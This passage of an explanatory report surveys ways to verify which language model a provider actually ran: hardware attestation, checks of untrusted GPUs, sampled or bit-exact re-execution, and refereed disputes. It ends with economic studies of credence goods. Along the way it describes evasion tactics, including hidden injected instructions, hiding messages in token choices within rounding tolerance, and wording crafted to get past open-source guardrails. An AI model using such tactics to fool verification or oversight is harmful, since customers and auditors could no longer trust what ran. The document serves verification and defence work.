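The loader can close this gap by hashing the weights and running only those that match a hash in its measured settings. Tinfoil, a smaller provider, already turns a settings file into a set of expected measurements for each release and records them in a public log, according to its *attestation architecture*. Adding a hash of the weights to such a file would make the model's identity part of the attestation.

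Developers often adapt a model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour but leaves the original weights untouched. A hash of the original weights alone would therefore be the same with or without the adapter. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that combines hashes of the agent's program, the model, the adapter and other components into one attested identity. To save time, Omega measures the hardware and system software once, and each later report covers only the parts that can change.

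Evidence about a particular answer also has to include the prompt and the answer. The protected machine can do this by signing one statement that contains:

- the hash of the weights and any adapter
- the hash of the full text the model received, including hidden instructions
- the sampling settings and random seed
- the hash of the answer

The quote must contain the public key for this signature. Otherwise, the provider could sign the statement on an ordinary computer. The machine could also request a new quote for each answer and put a hash of the statement in the quote's 64-byte data field.

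An encrypted session gives the customer some of this assurance without a signature, because only the attested machine could have decrypted the prompt and encrypted the reply. But it wouldn't convince a court or an auditor, because the customer's software holds the same session key and could have encrypted a made-up answer. Cohere's certificate may not convince them either. Cohere's description of what it confirms includes the policy, the processor, the GPU and the software, but not the prompt or the answer. Omega comes closer to what an auditor needs because it keeps a tamper-evident log in which each entry links an output to its input, its context, the attested identity and the rules that applied.

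The evidence must also be recent, or a provider could attest a trustworthy machine once and replay that evidence from an untrustworthy one. On AMD machines, Cohere's client sends a new random number, called a nonce, each time it fetches the machine's public key, and rejects any evidence that lacks it. On Intel machines, an Intel service runs a similar exchange and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. Cohere says a third party can verify this token later. On AMD machines, the customer's own software signs the result with a temporary key, so nobody else can verify it afterwards.

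Cohere's app also shows a green shield next to each protected model. The company warns customers not to rely on the shield, because nothing connects it to the machine that served a particular request.

### Extending the protected area to the GPU

Most of a language model's arithmetic runs on a graphics processor (GPU) or similar accelerator, a separate chip with its own memory. Data reaches this chip over a link that the server's owner controls, so if only the main processor were protected, the owner could read or change the prompt, weights and activations on their way to the GPU.

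NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode for this purpose. Schambach and colleagues describe how the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU before using it:

1. The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU returns a report of its measurements and the nonce, signed with an attestation key that it generated at start-up. An identity key built into the chip has signed this attestation key.
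3. The virtual machine follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them.
4. It reads the driver and firmware versions in the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for those versions and compares them with the report.

The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on a secret key. The virtual machine then encrypts data and places it in ordinary memory, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The GPU sends replies back the same way. The server's owner can watch this traffic but sees only encrypted data, and any change to it will fail an integrity check. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the same kind of link in Model Vault. The data is unencrypted inside the GPU while the chip works on it, so the GPU has to switch off debugging tools and performance counters that could reveal it.

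The GPU's report covers its firmware and drivers but not the model, so a valid report from an H100 would look the same whichever weights the chip held. Evidence about the weights has to come from the program that loads them, which runs on the main processor.

Large models need many GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B would take at least eleven H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each at 16 bits per weight, and three at 4 bits. Cohere's *Supported Models* lists a single H100 for every model in the encrypted service, though the company says it is adding larger models. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can already put eight GPUs into one protected machine, but data passes between them unencrypted over NVLink, the company's fast connection between chips. The Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink too, and NVIDIA says its next generation, Vera Rubin, protects a full rack of 72 GPUs.

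When a service runs on several machines, they can check one another. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a network in which each machine verifies the others' credentials before it opens an encrypted connection. Google issues those credentials only to machines that pass attestation. A user's phone checks the first machine and relies on that machine to check the next.

### Checking an untrusted GPU

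Another approach uses an ordinary, unprotected GPU. A small program runs in a trusted execution environment on the main processor, sends the heavy arithmetic to the GPU and checks the results. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh introduced this approach for neural networks in 2018, in a system called Slalom.

The check relies on a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Suppose the program asks the GPU to multiply the matrices used earlier to explain sumcheck:

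A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The GPU returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. To test this, the program picks a secret random list of numbers r, say (2, 3), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

- Br = (5 × 2 + 6 × 3, 7 × 2 + 8 × 3) = (28, 38)
- A(Br) = (1 × 28 + 2 × 38, 3 × 28 + 4 × 38) = (104, 236)
- Cr = (19 × 2 + 22 × 3, 43 × 2 + 50 × 3) = (104, 236)

The results agree, so the program accepts C. If the GPU had returned 20 instead of 19, the first entry of Cr would have been 106. Whoever controls the GPU could add errors that cancel out if they knew r, such as raising the 19 by 3 and lowering the 22 by 2, but they have to guess r. If the program draws the entries of r from a finite field with p elements, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p.

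The program only multiplies a matrix by a list, never by another matrix. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. It takes even fewer when B holds the model's weights, because the program can calculate Br once and reuse it for many requests, as long as r stays secret.

Earlier systems of this kind worked well for image-recognition networks, in which the steps between matrix products are simple enough for the main processor. Language models are harder because their attention step scores how relevant each token is to every other token, so a 6,000-token prompt produces tables of 36 million scores. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, found that moving such tables between the GPU and the main processor, and calculating softmax on the main processor, took up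 much of the time. Their system, VeriAttn, leaves the whole attention calculation on the GPU and checks the results, which requires two changes to the method.

Freivalds' check needs exact integers, but attention produces floating-point numbers with rounding errors. VeriAttn draws r from a normal distribution and accepts a result if A(Br) and Cr differ by no more than a tolerance ε. Chen and colleagues set ε by measuring honest GPUs. If the largest error in any row has size σ, the probability that one check misses it is at most 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error ten times the tolerance would pass one check about 8% of the time, but five independent checks only about three times in a million.

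Softmax also needs its own check, because Freivalds' method doesn't work for exponentials. VeriAttn uses the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Suppose the scores are 1 and 2, and the GPU returns 2.718 and 7.389. The program picks secret whole numbers, say 3 and 2, and calculates

ln(2.718³ × 7.389²) ≈ 7 and 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7

One logarithm can therefore check a whole row of exponentials. If the GPU changes two or more values in the row, the errors might cancel out by chance, but a wider range of secret numbers makes this less likely.

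The tolerance is a weak point. An error no bigger than ε has at least a 68% chance of passing each check, so a dishonest operator could make very small changes throughout the model. Chen and colleagues treat differences of this size as normal variation and cite research showing that language models often tolerate them. That research is reasonable evidence about accidental errors, but weaker evidence about errors chosen to influence the answer.

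VeriAttn works with any GPU, including older and cheaper ones, and Chen and colleagues tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It doesn't keep data private from the GPU's operator, because the GPU processes the data unencrypted, whereas several earlier systems disguised the data before sending it. The customer must still trust the main processor's hardware and attestation, since the program that runs the checks depends on them.

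### Services in use

Allen and colleagues distinguish confidentiality from integrity, which means that the stated program ran on the stated input. The largest attested services mainly promise confidentiality.

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Willison (2024), in *11th June 2024*, quotes its central promise that a device will send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* adds that even staff dealing with an outage must not be able to bypass the privacy protections, and that an attacker should not be able to single out one user's data.

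Private Cloud Compute first ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces its extension to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the service. Attestation of components that could leak user data relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so compromising one would not be enough to fake it. Apple planned to phase in these protections during a summer preview and to publish all the software for inspection. Only Apple can approve software for the service.

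Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outside researchers check the public log of releases and run the software with demonstration models. These tools help researchers look for privacy flaws, but don't show which weights answered a particular user's request.

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. The service runs Gemini models on Google's own accelerators, and at launch it offered outsiders less to check. Google publishes hashes of the server programs before they handle any requests, but its machines check one another against internal reference values. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. It also commissioned an audit from NCC Group (2025), which reviewed the source code of the server that receives users' requests and the design of the public log. Such an audit can show that the software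 was sound when the auditors saw it, but users still have to trust Google that the same software is running today. The published hashes also cover only the programs, not the model weights.

Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp also centres on privacy. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* quotes Meta as saying that neither it nor WhatsApp can read the messages that the service's AI processes.

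Among these services, Cohere's lets customers check the most. They can compare the measurements with published values on every connection. Many of the models are open, so a hash of the official weights would be easy to obtain. If Cohere added that hash to its measurements, customers could verify the model as well as the software. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the purpose of the service as protecting prompts and responses, and says that attestation would detect substituted code, but does not say that it would detect substituted weights.

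### The leading developers' public APIs

Most businesses use the strongest models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Attestation was only starting to reach these APIs in late 2026. OpenAI presented a feature called Private Inference in September. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November. OpenAI describes the hardware as attested, and the stated aim is to process sensitive data without the company seeing it. Customers outside the pilot still cannot verify which model answered them and have to trust what OpenAI tells them.

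Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs sets out design principles rather than describing a service that customers can use. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, cites the OpenAI test and white papers from OpenAI and Anthropic as signs that the leading developers are adopting the technology. Google's Private AI Compute handles requests from features on Google devices, such as Pixel phones, which is different from attesting the answers that outside businesses buy through the Gemini API.

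A business that wants attested answers now can use smaller hosts of open models, such as Tinfoil, Phala and NEAR AI. Miller puts the combined share of providers that use trusted execution environments at 0.5% or less on OpenRouter, which handles about 25 trillion tokens a day.

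## The case for re-running a sample

Mathematical proofs and attestation can both cover every answer a provider sends. Supporters of re-execution argue that most customers don't need such complete coverage. A provider usually substitutes a cheaper model to save money, and it saves little unless it does so on many requests. A checker can therefore pick a few answers at random, run the declared model again on the same inputs and compare the results. If the provider can't predict which answers the checker will pick, it has to treat every answer as a possible test.

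Re-running a sample leaves the provider's own work almost unchanged. The provider needs no proof system or protected hardware, though it may have to record some extra information. The re-run is also quicker than the original, because the checker can process the finished answer in a single pass.

### How many answers to check

Suppose that a fraction f of a provider's answers are false, meaning that something other than the declared model and settings produced them. One random check misses the cheating with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of catching at least one false answer is therefore

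1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the answers are false, 300 checks catch the provider with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The number of checks grows quickly as cheating becomes rarer:

| Share of false answers | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

To be likely to catch a provider that misreports a fraction f of its answers, a checker needs about 3/f checks. This number doesn't depend on the total number of answers, so a large provider needs no more checks than a small one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the example of a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. A sample of 3,200 records catches it with 96% probability, whether it has a million records or a billion.

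Sampling works poorly against a provider that cheats rarely and for a specific purpose. If it falsifies only one answer in a million, such as a ruling on a valuable insurance claim, 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding it.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false answer. If it detects only half of them, the checker needs twice as many checks. If one honest answer in 1,000 fails the check, 3,200 checks will produce about three false alarms, so the checker must decide how many failures to tolerate. The provider must also commit to its answers before it learns which ones the checker has picked.

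Penalties can make even a small chance of detection a deterrent. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a service whose operators deposit cryptocurrency and lose it if a re-run contradicts their answer. If an operator gains G from a false answer, loses S if a check exposes it, and faces a check with probability p, its expected gain is

(1 − p)G − pS

Cheating loses money on average when p is greater than G/(G + S). If the service checks one answer in 100, the operator's loss when caught must be more than 99 times what it could gain by cheating. A dishonest operator that only wants to save computing costs gains a fraction of a cent per answer, so a modest deposit is enough to deter it. But Alves and colleagues also propose their service for settling prediction markets and running trading bots, where one false answer could be worth far more than the cost of computing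 it.

### Why two honest runs differ

An honest re-run often gives a slightly different result, because the order of floating-point additions can vary. One entry of a matrix product may be a sum of 4,096 products. The software cuts this sum into pieces, adds each piece on a different part of the chip, and combines the totals. Cutting the sum differently gives slightly different rounding errors.

Cankaya ran models from several families on standard software to find out what changes the result. Repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as five things stayed the same: the chip, the software versions, the number format, the way the model was divided among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Changing the batch size often changed the result, because the software chooses different routines for tables of different sizes. The content of the other requests in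 the batch never changed the result.

The chip affects the result because each generation of NVIDIA hardware has its own circuits for adding products and its own approximations for functions such as exponentials. In one test, an A100 and an H100 gave different results, but two versions of the H100 and an H200 all gave identical results. Software updates can also change results. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, changed one model's activations by 1% to 5%.

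The only real randomness Cankaya found came from routines that let different parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In the tests, only certain routines for unpacking integer-quantized weights did this. Anyone who knew the conditions of the original run could predict the other differences.

When two candidate tokens almost tie, a rounding difference can change the rest of the answer. Checkers avoid this by running the model over the provider's own answer, so one swapped token doesn't spoil the comparison of the rest.

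### Accepting small differences

*TOPLOC*, from the company Prime Intellect, compares activation fingerprints within a margin. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the output of the model's last layer. Large values are the most stable because rounding distorts a result most when two numbers nearly cancel and leave a value close to zero. A compact encoding fits each record into 258 bytes, while the full activations for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes.

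The checker recomputes these floating-point values and compares their exponents, which give their rough size, and their mantissas, which give their digits. The check fails if too many exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average, on a scale from 0 to 127. In the tests on different GPUs, the largest average mantissa difference for an honest run was 6.3.

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Intellect-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The method accepted every honest answer, even when the provider used an A100 and the checker used one or two RTX 4090 gaming cards. It rejected every answer in which the provider had:

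- substituted another of the tested models, including Llama 3.1 70B
- added a hidden instruction, such as one to always praise tacos
- used 16-bit arithmetic instead of the promised 32-bit

These error rates of zero are less impressive than they look, because the thresholds came from error statistics gathered in the same experiments and most of the alterations were large. According to the paper, 8-bit arithmetic differs from 16-bit by only a small margin, and the method may detect that difference reliably only if the provider and checker use the same hardware setup.

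Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR to catch smaller changes. Its main version, Token-DiFR, needs only the answer's tokens and the random seed. Many servers sample a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and choosing the highest total. At temperature 1, suppose the candidates are:

- "Paris": score 7.0, random number 0.2, total 7.2
- "Lyon": score 6.1, random number 1.4, total 7.5

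The server picks "Lyon". A checker with the same seed generates the same random numbers, so it also picks "Lyon", unless rounding has reversed a near tie. If the provider returned "Paris" instead, the checker would record a divergence of 7.5 − 7.2 = 0.3. The checker averages these divergences over many tokens. With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares activations instead. The provider and checker use the same random matrix to compress thousands of values to a handful, which roughly preserves the distance between any two sets of activations. They don't need to share a sampling seed, but the provider has to save the compressed values.

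Karvonen and colleagues tested both versions on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using A100 and H200 GPUs. The table gives their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, counting only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches:

| What the provider changed | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
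|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate values cut to 8 bits | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Token-DiFR needs many tokens because a slightly altered model still picks the expected token most of the time. Several hundred tokens are enough to detect a 4-bit copy, so a single long answer may be enough. Cutting the stored values to 8 bits is a subtler change, and detecting it takes thousands of tokens. That usually means combining many answers, so the result describes the whole batch rather than any one answer. Token-DiFR missed the small temperature change for this model when the honest comparison runs came from mixed hardware, but detected it when the checker and provider used the same setup.

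The method is also harder to fool than tests that measure only how probable a provider's tokens are. In one experiment, a provider running a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the temperature until its answers looked as probable as the genuine model's. A test based on average probability then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

Someone still has to decide how much variation to accept as honest. Karvonen and colleagues planned to count runs with two different software packages as honest. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the packages diverged from the reference about as much as a server with 8-bit stored values, so they left that package out of their main analysis. A margin narrow enough to catch small cheats can also penalise a provider for its choice of software.

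This problem also came up when they tested five commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched its advertised 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score therefore shows that a provider's setup differs from the reference, but not that the provider cheated or that its answers are worse.

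Another weakness of activation fingerprints, which *TOPLOC* acknowledges, is that they show that the right model processed the text but not that it wrote the text. A provider could let a small model write the answer and then run the large model over it once to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider would save nothing, because it would still have to run the correct model. This is only partly convincing, because a single pass over a finished text is several times more efficient than generating it, a saving the checker also relies on. Token-DiFR would detect this substitution, because the small model's tokens would not fit the large model's scores and the shared seed.

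SVIP, a method from 2024, avoids re-running the large model. It trains a small extra model to turn the large model's final activations into a label that depends on the prompt and on a secret. Activations from a different model should give the wrong label. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that SVIP needs separate training for each model and a trusted intermediary to hand out the secrets. The intermediary also has to keep changing the secrets, because a provider could pose as a customer to learn them.

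### Reproducing every bit

If a re-run only has to match the original within a tolerance, a determined adversary can exploit the margin. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is concerned with rival states that want to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. An operator could hide messages in token choices that fall within the margin, or run unreported work alongside the reported work and blame the differences on rounding. If every bit has to match, the operator can't excuse any difference as rounding.

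Cankaya therefore proposes that the provider run its normal software and record the conditions of each run. Most of these conditions rarely change, including the chip, weights and software versions, but the batch size changes often, so the provider has to log it at every step. The provider can also save a hash of one set of activations from the last layer, which depend on nearly all the computation before them. The checker recreates the run, hashes the same activations and compares the two hashes, which gives a clear pass or fail.

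The checker doesn't need the same kind of chip that produced the output. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, including every rounding step. For one instruction that calculates exponentials, it uses a 4-gigabyte table of the hardware's output for every possible 32-bit input. The tests used Qwen3-4B and four GPUs (the A100, H100, L40 and L40S). The program reproduced every value in the model's feed-forward blocks, which hold most of its weights, when the GPUs used an open-source library of matrix routines. It also matched all 71 million values compared in an attention block on a 4,000-token text, and it matched a complete run of the model on an A100.

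The one remaining gap with NVIDIA's own library occurred on an H100 with a 100-token text. The chip used a proprietary routine that the program could not imitate, and 37.9% of the values in one step differed. The program also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models. But Cankaya found that real GPUs gave repeatable results for several such models, and expects that the program could be extended to them.

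Detecting the smallest changes requires this precision. When Cankaya re-ran A100 work on an H100 without imitating the A100, using a different quantization format caused a discrepancy more than 20 times the normal difference between the chips. The effect of a wrong batch size could not be distinguished from that normal difference. A provider could therefore hide extra requests from a checker that uses another kind of chip and only looks for approximate agreement.

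EigenAI instead requires everyone to use the same type of GPU, the same software and routines that always add numbers in a fixed order. Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, and across 10,000 runs every result matched exactly. Results from an A100 and an H100 never matched. They also found that faulty memory could change results, so operators must turn on error correction. This approach is simpler to check, but it excludes providers with other hardware.

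Integer arithmetic removes that restriction, because the order of addition doesn't affect a sum of integers. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes tritify, a program that runs models entirely in integers. Tritify split the 107-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air across three different machines and prompted the model for the capital of France. The seven-token answer and a hash of the activations at each of the 46 layers matched those from a single machine.

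The provider would have to serve the integer version, which Karim says is no faster than ordinary inference. Its output can also differ from the floating-point model's. On a 512-token test with a small Qwen model, the two versions had different top tokens at three positions. Results can still depend on how work is batched, because the program sets the scale for rounding activations from the largest value present. Karim presents the work as a basis for verification, not a finished protocol. A defence against dishonest servers would also need rules for choosing samples and a way to make servers commit to their intermediate results.

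### Settling a dispute between two providers

Exact results also allow a referee with little computing power to settle disputes. The customer sends the same request to two providers and accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, the referee finds the first step where their computations differ and re-runs only that step. This method, called refereed delegation, identifies the correct answer if at least one provider is honest.

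Suppose the computation has about a million steps. Each provider commits to the state of its computation after every step, and the referee asks both for the state after step 500,000. If the two states match, the first difference comes later; otherwise, it comes at or before that step. Each question halves the range, so after about 20 questions the referee has a single step with an agreed input and two different outputs. The referee runs that step to see which provider was wrong.

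Verde, a system the company Gensyn presented in 2025, applies this method to machine learning. Each step is one operation in the model, such as a matrix product, so the referee never has to run the whole model. Two honest providers with different GPUs would normally disagree at the first rounding difference, so Verde includes a library of routines that fix the order of additions. The same approach can be used for training.

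With two providers, the customer pays for two runs of every request, and the method fails if the providers collude or secretly belong to the same company. EigenAI runs the computation once and repeats it only after a challenge. One honest checker is then enough to notice a false answer, but a committee decides whether the answer was false. Its members re-run the whole request inside trusted execution environments and vote. Alves and colleagues assume that at least two-thirds of the deposited money belongs to honest members.

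### Checking a random path through the model

Anchuri and colleagues propose a cheaper check in which nobody re-runs the model. The provider commits to every activation with a Merkle tree, and the verifier holds a commitment to the correct weights. The verifier then checks a random path from the output back to the input:

1. It picks a random value in the output layer.
2. The provider reveals that value, the values that fed into it and the weights that connect them, with proof that they match the commitments.
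3. The verifier recalculates the chosen value. For example, inputs of 2 and 3 with weights of 0.5 and 1 give 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4.
4. It picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check one layer further back, until it reaches the prompt.

Checking isolated values at random would work less well than checking a path. Anchuri and colleagues found that two models' activations often differ noticeably only in later layers, so a check in an early layer could pass even though the output was wrong. A path always includes the later layers, and it ends at a prompt that the provider cannot change.

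The provider can commit to a run of Llama-2-7B in milliseconds. In tests on 25 texts, the method distinguished the chat version of this model from the base version, although their weights differ by only about 5%. The team also tried to forge activations that would fit a false output by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error. None of the about 3.5 million paths they checked through these forgeries came close to passing.

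These results cover only the attacks the team tried. A provider that changed a single value in a layer of N values would escape detection on any one path with a probability of at least 1 − 1/N. The layers of Llama-2-7B are 4,096 values wide, so by the detection formula, catching such a change with 95% probability would take about 12,300 paths. Anchuri and colleagues say that protection against arbitrary cheating with language models remains an open problem. The check also reveals some of the model's weights and activations, so unlike a zero-knowledge proof, it doesn't keep the model secret.

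### Who can run the checks

Most of these methods require the checker to have the model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can check a provider of open models such as Llama, but customers of a company that keeps its weights secret have to rely on the company itself or on an auditor it trusts with a copy. Karvonen and colleagues say their methods let such a company monitor its own servers but do not let outsiders verify it.

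The checker may also need the provider's cooperation. Token-DiFR requires the provider to accept a seed chosen by the customer and to disclose how it samples tokens. Customers can avoid needing the seed by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the top-scoring token. But few customers use that setting for everything, and a dishonest provider could run the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

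*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for customers who don't have the model's weights. The check works only if the provider runs the model on prompts it cannot read, because they are encrypted or otherwise disguised. The customer hides three test tokens in the prompt and compares the model's scores for them with a list that a trusted party calculated in advance. In tests on small Llama and Qwen models, ordinary GPU variation changed the scores by at most 10.9 in total. A single step of further training changed them by at least 471, and 8-bit quantization by at least 3,499. The provider could still skip some of the other tokens without the customer noticing, and this kind of private computation is much slower than ordinary inference.

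Re-running a sample of answers exactly gives a definite result for each answer in the sample, but only statistical evidence about the rest. A customer who depends on a particular answer should ask for a re-run of that answer, which is possible only if the provider has kept the prompt, the seed and the other details of the original run.

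## The case that evidence of process says little about quality

If a model makes a mistake, an exact re-run will repeat it. A mathematical proof or an attestation of how the faulty answer was produced will be just as valid as one for a correct answer. Most customers care which model they get only because they hope a good model will give good answers, so sceptics argue that evidence about the model does not show those customers whether the answers are good.

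*Sable* (2026), which presents a proof system for language models, defines the statement that a provider proves as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output, W the committed weights, x the prompt and r a random seed. This equation can hold whether or not y is true. If a customer asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney", the provider can prove that the model gave this answer. If an employee corrected the answer to "Canberra", the provider could no longer prove that it came from the model.

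The word "correct" has a narrow meaning in this field. Anchuri and colleagues define the correct output as whatever the model returns for a query. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a system for checking models that run on other people's machines, and it offers "correctness guarantees". Its examples of incorrect results come from providers that skip layers, quantize weights, cut answers short or reuse old data. If the model runs as specified and invents a medical fact, the output still counts as correct.

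Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) give the clearest warning in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They built a system that proves a safety filter, or guardrail, screened an AI agent's response. The developer loads an open-source guardrail into a trusted execution environment, then adds the private agent. The hardware signs a hash of the guardrail's code together with a hash of the prompt and response. The check detected all 210 simulated attacks, which altered the guardrail, the attestation or the response.

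The guardrails themselves were much less reliable. Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful content, caught 54% of the unsafe examples in a set of conversations. Of the examples it passed as safe, 13% were unsafe, and a developer could have supplied a valid proof for each one. Loki, a fact-checking guardrail, caught 81% of non-factual cases, but 29% of the cases it flagged were factual.

A dishonest developer doesn't have to rely on these errors, because the guardrail is open source and the developer can search for wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers and still shows them a valid proof. They warn against calling such evidence "proof-of-safety" and recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that researchers have tested and judged to be good, which leaves the question of quality to those researchers.

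### What a mechanic's customer can check

Economists have studied a similar problem in repair shops and doctors' offices. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the everyday advice to ask for the old part when a mechanic replaces one in your car. The old part is evidence that the mechanic did the work on the bill, but most customers can't tell from it whether the car needed a new one.

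In such markets, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and can cheat in three ways:

- Undertreatment: the seller supplies a cheap treatment when the buyer needs an expensive one.
- Overtreatment: the seller supplies an expensive treatment when a cheap one would do.
- Overcharging: the seller supplies the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish two protections. Verifiability prevents overcharging because the buyer can see and prove which treatment the seller supplied. Liability prevents undertreatment because the seller must supply a treatment good enough to solve the problem.

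A proof of inference shows that the provider ran the model it billed for, so a provider can't charge for Llama 3.1 405B and run the 70-billion-parameter version. It doesn't make the provider responsible for the result. A liability rule for AI would do that, for example by making the provider pay compensation for a wrong answer, whichever model wrote it.

In theory, either protection is enough if buyers are alike and stay with the seller who diagnoses their problem. Suppose the cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and the expensive one costs 6. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and half of all buyers need the expensive treatment.

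With liability alone, the seller supplies the cheapest treatment that works and always charges the higher price. Some buyers overpay, but all of them get their problem solved, so trading at a price of 8 is worthwhile for them.

With verifiability alone, the seller's behaviour depends on profit margins. A seller who charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one earns 4 on the first and 2 on the second, and is tempted to undertreat. At prices of 6 and 10, the seller earns 4 either way and has no financial reason to cheat. Buyers can work this out from the prices and allow for it when deciding whether to trade, so the theory predicts that sellers will choose equal margins and supply what each buyer needs.

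### The laboratory test

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested this prediction in *The Economics of Credence Goods* with 936 students, who traded for real money. Each group had four sellers and four buyers and played 16 rounds, with the costs and values given above. A seller posted two prices, and a buyer then decided whether to trade without knowing which treatment they needed. If they traded, the seller learned what the buyer needed and chose a treatment and a price. A treatment that didn't solve the problem was worth nothing to the buyer, who still had to pay. A player who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

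The software enforced verifiability, liability, both or neither. The team also varied whether buyers could choose among the four sellers and whether they could recognise a seller from earlier rounds, which made 16 versions of the market. The table shows the percentage of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved in each:

| Market | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
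| Assigned seller, anonymous | 18 | 16 | 84 | 81 |
| Assigned seller, recognisable | 27 | 30 | 72 | 71 |
| Choice of sellers, anonymous | 13 | 34 | 92 | 88 |
| Choice of sellers, recognisable | 14 | 46 | 96 | 93 |

In the simplest market, verifiability made almost no difference. With it, 60% of buyers who needed the expensive treatment got the cheap one, compared with 53% when neither rule applied. Many buyers stopped trading after a bad experience. With verifiability alone, buyers earned an average of 1.06 points per round, less than they would have earned by refusing every trade.

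Only about 4% of the price pairs under verifiability had the equal margins that the theory predicted. The most common pair was 6 and 8. It would give buyer and seller an average of 3 points each if the seller were honest, but it makes undertreatment more profitable.

Even when sellers earned the same margin on both treatments, they often supplied the expensive one to buyers who didn't need it. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to some sellers' dislike of earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller who supplies the cheap treatment earns 2 while the buyer gains 6. If the seller supplies the expensive treatment instead, the seller still earns 2, but the buyer also gains only 2.

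In their 2006 paper, Dulleck and Kerschbamer recommended asking for the old part. In the 2011 paper with Sutter, they concluded that this can't be an effective remedy and called the reversal somewhat ironic.

Verifiability did better in the other rows of the table. When buyers could choose among sellers, the players achieved 34% of the possible gains with verifiability and 13% without either rule. When buyers could also recognise sellers, the figures were 46% and 14%. Customers of AI services can usually choose among many named providers, so these rows are more relevant to them than the first. Liability still did far better, with 92% and 96%.

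### How far the experiment applies to AI services

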